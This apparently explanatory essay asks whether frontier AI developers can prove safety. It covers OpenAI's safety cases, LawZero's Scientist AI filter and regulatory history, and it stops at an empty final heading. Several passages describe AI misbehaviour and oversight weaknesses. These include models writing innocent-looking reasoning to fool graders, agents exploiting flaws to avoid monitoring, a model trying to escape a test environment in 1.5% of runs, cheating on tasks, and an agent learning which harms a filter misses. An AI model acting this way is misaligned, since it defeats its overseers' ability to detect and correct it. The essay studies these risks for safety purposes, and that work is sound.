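OpenAI has since proposed a different way to measure capability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want companies to show that they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability. They would set the levels mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, along with other evaluations. Prediction can keep improving after a model has passed every task in a test suite, so this measure might avoid METR's problem.

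OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The published figures also come from OpenAI's internal code, which outsiders can't check. Perplexity could at best indicate when a company should have to demonstrate safety. It doesn't measure whether the model is safe, and as Raman and colleagues explain, even direct measures of capability are imperfect proxies for risk.

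### Safety cases at OpenAI

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines on safety cases for frontier training. They cover reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines do not cover internal or public deployment.

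IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* describes OpenAI guidelines that combine better training with containment and monitoring. Under the guidelines, developers should attack their own test environments to find weaknesses, keep records that agents can't alter, and stop rewarding models that cheat on tasks. They should also track how often models recognise tests and set levels of recognition that would block a run. Senior managers would review each case, and any one of them could veto the run.

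Developers should not show a model's written reasoning to the automated graders used in training. If the graders penalised suspicious reasoning, the model could learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while behaving as before, and developers would lose one of their best ways of detecting deception.

thezvi thinks full implementation would put the industry miles ahead of where it is, but does not think it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his worries is that OpenAI works by listing risks and addressing each one. This is also the problem with the sixth claim in the weapons example, since a list can't include a danger that nobody has thought of.

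OpenAI now uses safety cases, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026). During research it relies heavily on restricting what models can reach, because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, the company is making a control argument and declining to make a trustworthiness argument.

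Outsiders can check a control argument by attacking the controls. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before it resumed frontier training on 1 October. Earlier in the year, a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to avoid monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes. Each repair makes the system safer, but a steady supply of new flaws is evidence that more remain. A developer can claim a low failure rate only once serious attackers have stopped finding new flaws.

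Developers can also gather evidence before a large training run by doing smaller ones. In August 2026, OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it used smaller-scale training to study the model's behaviour and test its safeguards. A demonstration before full training would need roughly this kind of evidence, although the larger run could still produce new abilities.

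An argument that a model is trustworthy would need several kinds of evidence. Apollo Research has begun a four-month assessment inside OpenAI of four claims, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes from the company's announcement. The claims are that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Records of internal use help with evaluation awareness because they cover real work. But they are persuasive only if monitors could detect subversion, since undetected subversion would also leave a clean record.

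Published incident figures do not yet help much to estimate a failure rate. OpenAI's six reports of misbehaviour in September described single cases without indicating how often such behaviour occurred, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape a restricted test environment in 1.5% of runs. To use that figure, a regulator would need to know how many runs there were and how strongly the test encouraged escape. If the figure came from 3 attempts in 200 runs, for example, the true rate under the same conditions could be nearly 4%.

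### Claims a developer can support now

A developer can support a claim that a model lacks a particular dangerous ability by showing that it also fails much easier versions of the task. Many smaller models could pass this way, and so could some frontier models for the harms that are hardest to cause. The claim should cover a limited period, because users find new ways to get more out of a model. It does not apply to an open-weight release unless the model falls so far short of the ability that outsiders could not close the gap by retraining it.

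Developers can also measure the rate of ordinary failures, such as wrong answers to customers' questions, down to roughly one in a million where tests are cheap and resemble real use. For a model that stays on the company's servers, they can show that a specific set of safeguards withstood a stated amount of skilled attack. Miotti's $100,000 minimum cost for bypassing safeguards is a claim of this kind. Such a claim is evidence of how hard the harm is to cause, but a regulator would still have to judge how many people might spend that much.

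No current method can show that a highly capable model will behave well when it believes nobody is watching. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's frontier launches before resigning in October, argues that current tests can't guarantee safe behaviour after deployment, according to Asianet Newsable. Most proposals ask for less than a guarantee, but the evidence also falls well short of Bengio's 99.999% standard for deceptive behaviour. A developer also can't credibly put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe below 1 in 100,000 when much of that probability comes from dangers its tests don't cover.

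A legislature could therefore require demonstrations about particular abilities and safeguards today without banning frontier AI. If it also required proof that the most capable models would not deceive their developers, no company could honestly pass with the methods available in December 2026.

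## Designs meant to be safe by construction

Testers start with a finished model and gather evidence about how it will behave. Some researchers want to start earlier, with a design whose safety follows from how engineers build it. If such a system could also compete with ordinary models, it would be the proof of feasibility that Bengio hopes for. In July 2026, his nonprofit, LawZero, published a mathematical argument for its design's safety, but without a trained system that anyone could test.

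### Proofs about a model of the world

The most ambitious version of the idea is guaranteed safe AI, a research programme that David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Bengio and others set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts. A mathematical world model describes how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification, also mathematical, states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model, and other people can check the proof.

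Suppose an AI system schedules a country's power stations. The world model might be a set of equations for how electricity flows and how often storms cut power lines. The specification might require that a hospital's chance of losing power stay below one in a million per day. The verifier would check each schedule before the operators used it and reject any it could not prove safe.

The proof guarantees safety only if its equations describe the world accurately. If a hospital loses power only when two lines fail independently on the same day, and storms cut lines ten times as often as the equations assume, the true risk could be 100 times the proven limit. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, and someone still has to show that the symbols match the world. Engineers can do this fairly well for a power grid, but nobody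 has comparable equations for how a chatbot's advice affects its readers.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, committed £59 million to this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme, whose first director was Dalrymple. The programme set out to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that checks another system's plans against such proofs, and to try it in areas like power grids, where good mathematical models already exist. Success there would show a regulator that the method works for those uses, but it would be little evidence that the method works for a general-purpose model, for which the specification may be even harder to write than the world model.

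Bengio now accepts much of this criticism. He told 80,000 Hours that it is essentially impossible to define harm with a formula in matters that involve people and society, and his own design tries to work without such a formula.

### How Scientist AI would work

LawZero would train on roughly the same text that companies use for today's models, but would label it differently. It would label most of the text as a record that somebody said something, with details of who, where and when. It would label only a small part as fact, such as checked mathematical proofs, program outputs and scientific measurements. Engineers would label whole sources rather than judge each sentence. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio gives the example of a job applicant who tells an interviewer "I agree with you". The applicant may be lying to get the job, but certainly said it.

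An ordinary language model learns to continue text, and so to imitate the people who wrote it. LawZero's model, which it calls a predictor, would learn to explain the text. Given a claim that the Earth is flat, the predictor would assign a probability to each possible explanation, including that the Earth really is flat and that the speaker belongs to a group with false beliefs. It would favour explanations that are simple and fit the rest of the data. Bengio compares present models to actors and the predictor to a psychologist, who tries to understand why people say things.

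Users could then ask a question in the format reserved for facts and get the probability that a statement is true, instead of what a person would be likely to say about it. Ideally, this would be the Bayesian posterior, the probability reached by starting with some degree of belief in every possible explanation and adjusting those beliefs to fit all the evidence.

The third ingredient is consequence invariance, meaning that training gives the predictor no feedback on the effects of its answers. Earlier researchers worried that a question-answering system rewarded for accurate forecasts could improve its score by making the world easier to predict. Bengio's predictor could forecast the effects of giving an answer, but its developers could not choose between versions of it based on those effects. For example, a company could not release two versions and keep the one that users liked better.

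The predictor only gives probabilities, so separate code is needed to act on them. The Logic's *The Small Team in Montreal Trying to Save the World from AI* reports that LawZero's immediate goal is a filter that companies could attach to existing models. Before an AI agent acts, the filter would use the predictor to estimate how likely the action is to cause a particular harm, and block the action if the probability is too high. LawZero hopes to later build its own agent, which would use the same predictor to identify actions that would achieve the user's goal safely.

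### How cautious the filter should be

A filter that relies on its most probable theory of the world will miss a danger that only a less likely theory predicts. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) proposes a filter that judges an action by a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic. The filter multiplies each theory's probability, given the evidence, by the chance of harm that the theory predicts, then uses the theory with the highest product. The paper tests this method only on a toy problem.

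In this invented example, three theories disagree about a proposed action:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of harm if it is true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.01% | 0.009% |
| B | 9% | 1% | 0.09% |
| C | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |

The three products add up to about 0.6%, which is the average chance of harm. If the limit were 1%, a filter that used the average would allow the action. The cautious filter would pick theory C, treat the chance of harm as 50%, and block the action.

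Let *P* be the probability of a theory and *h* the chance of harm it predicts. The selected theory has the largest product *P* × *h*, so *h*(true) ≤ *h*(selected) × *P*(selected) / *P*(true). Once the evidence has made the true theory the most probable one, *P*(selected) / *P*(true) is at most 1, so the real chance of harm cannot exceed *h*(selected), the figure the filter uses.

With enough independent observations, the true theory should eventually become the most probable. The guarantee is weaker when observations depend on one another, as they usually do in a changing world. With 99% confidence, the true theory's probability will never fall below 1% of its starting value. If it started at 1 in 1,000, a filter designed for this level of confidence would have to consider every theory with a probability above 1 in 100,000. If even one of those theories predicted harm, the filter could block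 a useful action. In the example, theory A is probably right, so the filter has probably blocked a harmless action.

Both bounds also assume that the true theory is among those the filter considers. LawZero makes a similar assumption in its later work, arguing that natural language, mathematics and computer code can together express any known scientific theory. That is plausible, but a real system could still fail to find a theory that these languages can express.

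### What the 2026 guarantee covers

A filter is little use if training has produced a predictor that consistently understates some danger. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to show that training is very unlikely to produce such a predictor. They call a predictor dangerous if using it with its own filter would raise the chance of a specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with a system that never answers.

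They argue that a serious harm would usually need many wrong answers that all support the same plan. Very few randomly initialised networks would give such answers. Training that ignores consequences also has no direct reason to seek those networks out. Their central result puts this into a formula:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones that are about equally far from the ideal answers. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* is 1 in 10 billion and *C* is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most 1 in 10 million. If *C* were 100 million, the upper limit would be 1 in 100.

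The formula follows almost immediately from the definitions, so the guarantee is only as strong as the reasons for thinking *R* and *C* are small. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either number directly in practice.

Bengio and colleagues use the example of a mental-health support chatbot to illustrate why *R* might be tiny. For the chatbot to severely harm 100 users, the filter might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each. If 1% of predictors made any given one of these 10,000 mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all of them would be 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues say their theorem does not assume independence.

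If the mistakes aren't independent, the share could be far larger. Even separately written computer programs often fail on the same inputs, and the answers here all come from a single network. One misunderstanding, such as not recognising that flattery can deepen a delusion, might cause all 10,000 mistakes. If 1 predictor in 100,000 had that misunderstanding, *R* would be at least 1 in 100,000. Training should make the misunderstanding rarer, since it counts as an inaccuracy, but the formula doesn't account for that improvement.

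Bengio and colleagues propose testing the claim by training many predictors from different random starting points and searching for dangerous ones among those of similar accuracy. They note that finding many dangerous predictors would refute a small *R*, but finding none would not prove it. By the 3/*n* rule, researchers would need about 3,000 training runs without a dangerous result to show that fewer than 1 run in 1,000 goes wrong. They could do that with small models, but would have to rely on the theoretical argument for frontier models, where a single run can be very expensive.

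The guarantee is also narrow. It covers predictors that mislead people because of goals or coordinated errors that arise within the predictor. It excludes mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, rigged training data and questions designed to trick the system. It doesn't yet cover agents built on the predictor, or several predictors that interact. If the training data contain little evidence that a chemical is toxic, even the ideal predictor may understate the danger, and its answer would still count as correct under the guarantee.

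### Accuracy and the meaning of harm

No computer can calculate the ideal probabilities exactly for so many statements, so a real predictor approximates them. Bengio and colleagues prove that confident errors become rare as training continues, but their proof assumes that the predictor gets steadily closer to the ideal answers on the questions people will ask, and a regulator would want evidence for that assumption. Even then, a predictor that has trained for a limited time may be overconfident about a few unusual questions, and an attacker can search for them.

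The predictor must also learn what a fact is from mathematics and computing, where checked facts are plentiful, and apply that concept to politics and psychology, where nearly all the evidence is what people have said. Bengio replies that a predictor that fails to do this should give uncertain answers, which would lead the filter to refuse. That would be a fairly safe failure, but a predictor could also misinterpret a question and answer confidently. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect that it won't, and recommend testing whether any real system gives consistent answers to rephrased, translated and contradictory statements.

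Defining harm in ordinary language avoids the need for a formula that no one can write. If a description has several meanings, the predictor can spread its probability across them, and the filter can refuse when one of the plausible meanings is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues leave people to choose which harms to describe. They say the description need not be perfect, because training never rewards the predictor for avoiding the harm and so gives it no reason to exploit gaps in the wording. This argument is good for the predictor but weaker for a filter attached to an ordinary agent, which may have learned to exploit any gap that helps it finish a task.

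A regulator would also find the filter's limit awkward to use. It limits how much an answer can raise the odds of harm compared with staying silent. A filter that allows anything short of a doubling would let an answer raise a risk from 1 in a million to nearly 2 in a million, or from 10% to about 18%. And staying silent is not always safe, for instance when someone asks whether a patient needs an ambulance.

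Small increases can also accumulate. If each of 10,000 answers raised the odds of a disaster by 0.1%, and the effects multiplied, they would together multiply the odds by about 22,000, turning a risk of 1 in a million into one of about 2%. Bengio and colleagues recognise this and say anyone deploying the system would have to show separately that the total stays within an acceptable limit.

### From theory to a working system

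LawZero launched in June 2025, according to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*. Bengio had not yet published the mathematics when he spoke to 80,000 Hours the following May. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced the theory paper on 2 July. Outside researchers can now check the argument, which is progress, but the paper gives only requirements for the step that labels the text, not a finished method, and leaves most of the experimental work for later.

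At the end of July, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components of Scientist AI. Bengio said in May that LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists and expected to have hundreds of millions soon, mostly from governments. He thought this would be enough for a proof of concept. Training a full-scale model from scratch would take billions.

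He described two kinds of experiment. In one, LawZero would train small models from scratch, with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and compare each with an ordinary open-weight model of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, it would fine-tune (further train) a larger existing model with the new method, then measure whether the model became less deceptive without becoming less capable. The second experiment would produce a more useful system for less money, but the mathematical guarantee applies only to models trained with the new method from the start.

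Measuring capability has already proved difficult. Bengio said that most of the open-weight models LawZero tried did worse on standard tests after a little further training on any data, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to those tests. A lower score after fine-tuning would therefore be weak evidence that Scientist AI had made a model less capable. A fair comparison would need a control model that received the same amount of ordinary training.

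The filter that LawZero wants to build first faces a harder problem. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a separately trained agent might learn which harmful actions the filter wrongly approves, and he called a filter "hopeless" against a fully adversarial agent. His long-term solution is to train the agent and the filter together as one network, and keep the agent away from situations where the filter is unreliable. LawZero cannot do this when it attaches a filter to another company's agent, so the attached filter, which companies could adopt soonest, would have the weakest assurance, especially if LawZero made it by fine-tuning.

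Such a filter could still be better than what companies use now. Anthropic, for example, chose its Mythos model to monitor Mythos, as Wiblin pointed out in the interview. If a company doesn't trust a model to act, it is odd to trust the same model to report on its actions. A filter that learned differently would be less likely to share the agent's faults or cover for it.

When LawZero launched, Bengio said the filter must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. By May 2026 he thought it could use less computing power because it would specialise in predicting harm. Wiblin estimated that a filter as capable as the agent would roughly double the computing cost.

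### Whether it could compete

Bengio expects a full Scientist AI to be at least as capable as an ordinary model of the same size. It could use the same kinds of neural network and most of the same data, and he thinks a system that learns causes will handle unfamiliar situations better. Wiblin was sceptical because he presumed companies would have invested in the method if it produced better models. Bengio replied that the companies had not yet seen the mathematics and that competing with each other left them little attention for a different approach.

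The design also gives up reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent progress in programming and scientific reasoning, as TIME explains. Scientist AI would instead learn practical skills from records of what other agents did and what happened next. It could also suggest experiments by estimating which ones would reduce its uncertainty most. These are sensible substitutes, but someone would have to train a system to find out whether they are good enough for long jobs such as writing and repairing a large program.

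Caution may also have a commercial cost. Bengio welcomes a predictor that gives uncertain answers when evidence is thin, but customers may prefer a confident model that is usually right. He expects early demand to come from fields such as banking, where one bad action can be very expensive and a company might accept a somewhat less capable model.

### What would count as proof of feasibility

LawZero's planned small experiments could provide a proof of concept. If the new models were clearly more honest than ordinary models of the same size, and just as capable, that would be a good reason to fund larger ones. This result wouldn't show that a frontier model could meet a safety requirement, since small models may simply lack the ability to behave worse. LawZero would need to train models of increasing size, show that their honesty advantage did not shrink, and then confirm the trend with a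 model close to the frontier.

A regulator should ask for a comparison between the system designed to be safe and the best ordinary models of similar cost. Independent evaluators should choose the tasks and keep them secret so that neither side can train for them. The tasks should include long jobs for agents, because that is what companies want to sell. The system designed to be safe need not win every comparison, but someone should decide before the results arrive how far it can fall behind and still count as competitive.

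Safety tests alone would not be enough, because a predictor might also recognise that it was being tested. Evaluators could inspect the training code and records as well, to confirm that no information about the effects of the predictor's answers had influenced which version the developer kept. Bengio and colleagues admit that this property is difficult to verify from a system's answers, so evaluators would need access inside the company. A second team should also be able to build a comparable system from the published method, since companies other than the one that invented the design would have to be able to meet the requirement.

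If the law required developers to show that their agents stay below a risk threshold, proving that this was feasible would take an agent that had stayed below the threshold in the setting where people would use it. A successful predictor would not prove that an agent built on it was safe.

A filter could meet a narrower requirement sooner, such as a rule that a company must block 99% of a listed set of harmful actions by its agents. The regulator would also need to know how many harmless actions the filter blocked. Suppose an agent takes a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. A filter that catches 99% of the harmful actions but also blocks 1% of the harmless ones would stop about 10,000 harmless actions a day, and customers would probably switch it off. If it blocked only 1 in 100,000 harmless actions, it would stop about ten a day, which an employee could review.

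## Whether showing feasibility moved regulators in other industries

Bengio predicts that governments would find it easier to require safety demonstrations if LawZero built a system that was both safe and competitive. Legislators' past decisions on comparable questions about car exhausts, refrigerants, medicines and oil platforms only partly support his prediction.

### Car exhausts

In the early 1960s, California tried almost exactly the sequence Bengio has in mind. The state would require exhaust controls on new cars only after a minimum number of developers had demonstrated devices that worked well enough at a reasonable cost. Carmakers said they could not be ready before the 1967 models. In 1964 the state approved four devices from outside suppliers, which made controls compulsory for the 1966 models. The carmakers then announced that they could meet the earlier date with their own equipment.

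This arrangement rewarded outside suppliers for inventing a device, but it gave carmakers a reason not to invent one, because their success would bring the rule into force. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay emission controls, according to federal appeals judge Leventhal's opinion in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). The companies settled.

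Congress reversed the order in December 1970, when it amended the Clean Air Act to require that 1975 cars emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) than the limits for 1970 models allowed. Johnson (2016), in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, explains that no existing technology could meet standards like these, and that the law let companies choose how to meet them. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, call this strategy technology forcing. According to Honda's *The CVCC Engine*, carmakers around the world called the standards unattainable.

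Congress imposed the requirement without proof that it could be met. Voters were angry about smog, and officials had lost patience with the industry. The health secretary had testified in 1967 that the technology "tended to meander along" until regulation pushed it forward.

Honda supplied a working example two years later. Its CVCC engine had a small extra chamber beside each spark plug, filled with a fuel-rich mixture that lit easily. The flame then spread into a much thinner mixture in the main cylinder, where the fuel burned slowly and more completely. *Honda Motor Company's CVCC Engine* (Abernathy and Ronan, 1980) reports that a high-mileage prototype emitted 0.26 grams of hydrocarbons and 2.57 grams of carbon monoxide per mile in the US Environmental Protection Agency's tests of October 1972. Both were below the 1975 limits of 0.41 and 3.4 grams per mile.

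Honda began this work before the Act, setting up a special team in 1969 because it was a small carmaker that needed an innovation to compete with Toyota and Nissan. In 1970 it spent about $25 million on the engine, more than either rival spent on all its pollution research. But the American limits made a clean engine much more valuable, and Honda intended from early on to sell licences.

Detroit's carmakers objected that the results came only from small cars. Engineers at Ford and General Motors (GM) also claimed that the design used 25% more fuel and cut engine power by 25%. In response, Honda fitted its cylinder heads to two GM cars, a Chevrolet Vega and a big V-8 Impala. Abernathy and Ronan report that both met the 1975 limits and used slightly less fuel than before. Ford, Chrysler, Toyota and Isuzu licensed the design.

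Honda also told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that, unlike most other carmakers, it would no longer ask for a delay, according to Time's *AUTOS*. Honda now had a commercial reason to want the deadline kept.

### Who had to prove that the technology existed

The Act let carmakers apply for a single one-year delay, but it put the burden on them to prove that effective technology was not available.

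William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, refused five applications in May 1972, before the agency had tested Honda's engine. He had data from 500 test cars. Only one met the limits, and none had run the 50,000 miles for which the law required cars to meet them. He therefore predicted each company's results by multiplying its cars' emissions at 4,000 miles by a deterioration factor. For Ford's hydrocarbons he used 0.8, which implied that the cars would get cleaner with age. The National Academy of Sciences had used 2.5. With his factor, a car emitting 0.3 grams at 4,000 miles would emit 0.24 at 50,000 miles and pass, but with the Academy's it would emit 0.75 and fail badly.

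The companies appealed, and in February 1973 the court sent the decision back to the EPA. Judge Leventhal held that the carmakers had met their burden by producing real tests that showed failure. To overcome those tests with a prediction, the EPA had to show that its method was reliable, and it had not.

Leventhal based this partly on how much harm each possible mistake would do. A needless delay would do little, because 1974 cars already emitted about 80% less hydrocarbon than cars without emission controls. Wrongly insisting on the standard could damage an industry that supported about one in seven American jobs. An EPA official had argued instead that the agency could relax an impossible standard later but could not take back a needless delay. Leventhal answered that relaxing it late would penalise the company that had prepared best, since the agency would probably lower the standard to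 a level the slowest of the big three carmakers could meet.

A judge who applied this reasoning to AI might well favour the regulator when approval can't be reversed, as with an open-weight release, and the company when it can withdraw the model. Leventhal's answer also raises a problem for Bengio, because a developer that spends heavily on a safer system gains from the rule only if it trusts the government not to relax it when rivals fall behind.

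Ruckelshaus knew about Honda's engine when he granted the delay in April 1973. The U.S. Senate's *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973) reprints his reasons. He found that Honda's type of engine could meet the standards, as could rotary and diesel engines, but that manufacturers could build only enough of them to satisfy a fraction of the demand for new cars. GM's president had expressed interest in 400,000 of Honda's engines for 1975, and Honda had replied that it had neither the interest nor the capacity.

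Most American cars would therefore depend on catalytic converters, which destroy pollutants in the exhaust. EPA staff were confident that GM could meet the standards for 93% of its sales, Ford for 55% and Chrysler for none. Suppliers of catalyst parts also warned of production problems, and Ruckelshaus gave their evidence particular weight because they stood to profit from an early deadline. He set limits strict enough to require catalysts in California, about a tenth of the market, and looser limits elsewhere. He expected the controls on a catalyst-equipped car to cost about $160 more than those on a 1973 model.

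Carmakers met the interim standards, but Congress and the EPA delayed the final ones again, according to *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program* by MECA, the trade body for makers of emission controls. The original hydrocarbon limit took effect with 1980 cars and the carbon monoxide limit with 1981 cars. Still, most American cars had catalysts by the 1975 model year, and Johnson thinks the industry probably would not have tackled the problem without regulation.

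Honda's success made it harder for Congress to abandon a rule it had already passed, but it did not produce the rule or prevent the delays. Most of Honda's rivals used a different technology to comply. Scientist AI could similarly help sustain a safety requirement that other companies met in some other way.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Companies used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. Replacing them in sprays was already feasible when the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, because manufacturers had cheap alternatives such as pumps and hydrocarbon propellants.

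CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, looked for substitutes in the late 1970s but cut the work back around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely. It had identified promising chemicals, but they would cost several times as much as CFCs, so nobody would buy them unless governments restricted CFCs. Producers argued that the science was unproven and that restrictions would be very expensive.

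In 1986, a year after British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica, DuPont publicly backed international limits on CFCs. It said it could have substitutes on the market in about five years if governments created the demand. In September 1987, countries agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Individual producers only had to stay within national limits and did not bear the burden of proof.

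Historians disagree about what this sequence shows. On one account, DuPont supported the treaty because it had substitutes ready and expected to beat its competitors. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, argued in *Ozone Diplomacy* that the treaty came first, and that companies invested heavily in substitutes once they knew CFC sales would fall.

The dates fit Benedick's account better, although they don't rule out a commercial motive. In 1987 DuPont knew which chemicals might work, but it had not finished testing their toxicity or worked out how to make them in bulk. Its executives still had enough evidence to believe the company could survive a 50% cut.

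Feasibility probably mattered more when governments later tightened the CFC treaty. As substitutes reached the market and the evidence of damage grew, governments agreed in 1990 to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. The EPA had estimated that the original treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring benefits in the trillions, mainly by preventing skin cancer deaths. When the expected benefits are that much larger than the costs, a government can accept considerable uncertainty about the cost of substitutes.

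### Medicines after thalidomide

American drugmakers have had to submit evidence of safety since 1938. Under the original law, a company could start selling a drug after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. The American AI Security Act would create a similar default for AI models.

The 60-day rule, which let a manufacturer sell a new drug unless the FDA objected within 60 days, nearly allowed thalidomide onto the American market. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, kept finding the application incomplete, and the 60 days restarted each time the manufacturer resubmitted it. She had held the drug back for more than a year when news arrived from Europe that it caused birth defects.

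Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, and his bill was close to failure when the thalidomide story broke in July 1962. Congress passed a strengthened version that October. The FDA now had to approve a drug before it could be sold, whereas previously a company could start selling if the agency didn't object. Companies also had to prove in well-controlled studies that their drugs worked. The American Medical Association objected that doctors should judge whether a drug worked.

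Congress did not wait for a drug company to demonstrate a safer medicine before it acted, but researchers already knew how to produce the evidence the law required because they had been running randomised trials since the 1940s. Developers of frontier AI have no equivalent method for showing that a highly capable model will behave well when unobserved. A proof of feasibility for AI would therefore need both a safe system and a way of demonstrating its safety that other people accept.

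In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of what the law cost. The number of new drugs had fallen from about 40 a year before 1962 to about 16 a year afterwards. He attributed the fall to the law and found little sign that it had kept bad drugs off the market. He estimated that the law left patients worse off by the equivalent of a 5–10% tax on their prescriptions.

Critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962, that many of the missing drugs might have been of little use, and that thalidomide would have made companies and doctors more careful under any law. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas tested part of this in 1978 by comparing the United States with Britain, where regulation was looser. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If research productivity in the United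 States would otherwise have fallen as much as it did in Britain, the American law roughly halved it. That is a large reduction, but much smaller than Peltzman's method implied. Neither calculation accounts for the disasters that the law may have prevented.

### Oil platforms and the Nimrod

On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea started a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 people died. A government inspector had visited the platform the month before and found little wrong.

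Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, concluded in 1990 that each operator should present a safety case for its own installation, and that officials should stop relying on detailed rules and brief inspections. The industry accepted his recommendations, and regulations made in 1992 barred operators from running a platform unless the Health and Safety Executive had accepted its safety case.

Lord Cullen recommended safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster showed the need for them. Feasibility was not much of an issue because onshore chemical plants had been writing similar reports since 1984. Oil companies also had little reason to claim that compliance was impossible, since they could keep operating existing platforms while they prepared their cases.

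The method can still fail badly. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's review of the crash (2009) found that the safety case was full of errors, missed the fatal danger, and left more than 40% of the hazards it identified unresolved. Because the Nimrod had flown for more than thirty years, the people involved assumed that it was safe and treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. After the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, Feynman had also criticised the assumption that past survival shows safety.

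BAE Systems, the manufacturer, prepared the Nimrod safety case for the Ministry of Defence, and QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave criticised all three. A requirement for an independently reviewed safety case can therefore produce a worthless document if everyone involved expects it to find the system safe. AI companies would face even more pressure to treat the case as a formality, because they would be writing it while a competitor prepared its next release.

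### How a working example helps

The car and ozone cases suggest three ways in which a working example can make a rule easier to impose or keep.

Showing feasibility can refute a claim that a standard is impossible to meet. Before 1972, carmakers could say that nobody had met the standards. After the EPA's tests, they had to argue about cost, engine size and production capacity, and Honda could answer some of those arguments with further tests. A regulator can weigh arguments about cost much more easily than a claim that the whole industry will have to shut down.

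A working example can also split the industry by giving one company a reason to want the rule. Honda gained an advantage over its larger rivals, and DuPont could expect to sell a more expensive product once CFCs were restricted. But the split may be narrow. In 1973 Ford and GM accepted catalysts for California while still opposing a national requirement.

Third, a working example can lower the expected cost of the rule. If officials think a rule would cost $5 billion if companies can comply and $200 billion if they cannot, and consider the two equally likely, the expected cost is about $103 billion. An example that raised the chance of compliance to 95% would reduce that to about $15 billion, even if compliance became no cheaper.

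All three effects are stronger when politicians already want to act. The Clean Air Act passed two years before Honda's tests, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol before DuPont had finished developing its substitutes. For medicines and oil platforms, a disaster prompted the requirement and an existing method of assessment made it workable. Bengio's optimism in 2026 also came from a run of incidents. His prediction therefore looks more plausible as a claim about whether a rule survives and grows stricter than about why legislators pass it.

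California's law of the early 1960s suggests that a legislature could pass a safety requirement before anyone has shown that AI systems can meet it. The requirement would take effect once independent evaluators confirmed that, say, two systems met it. This would give LawZero a clear target. Established developers would have the same reason as the carmakers to avoid meeting the requirement, so the law would also need a fixed deadline.

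### What the history cannot settle

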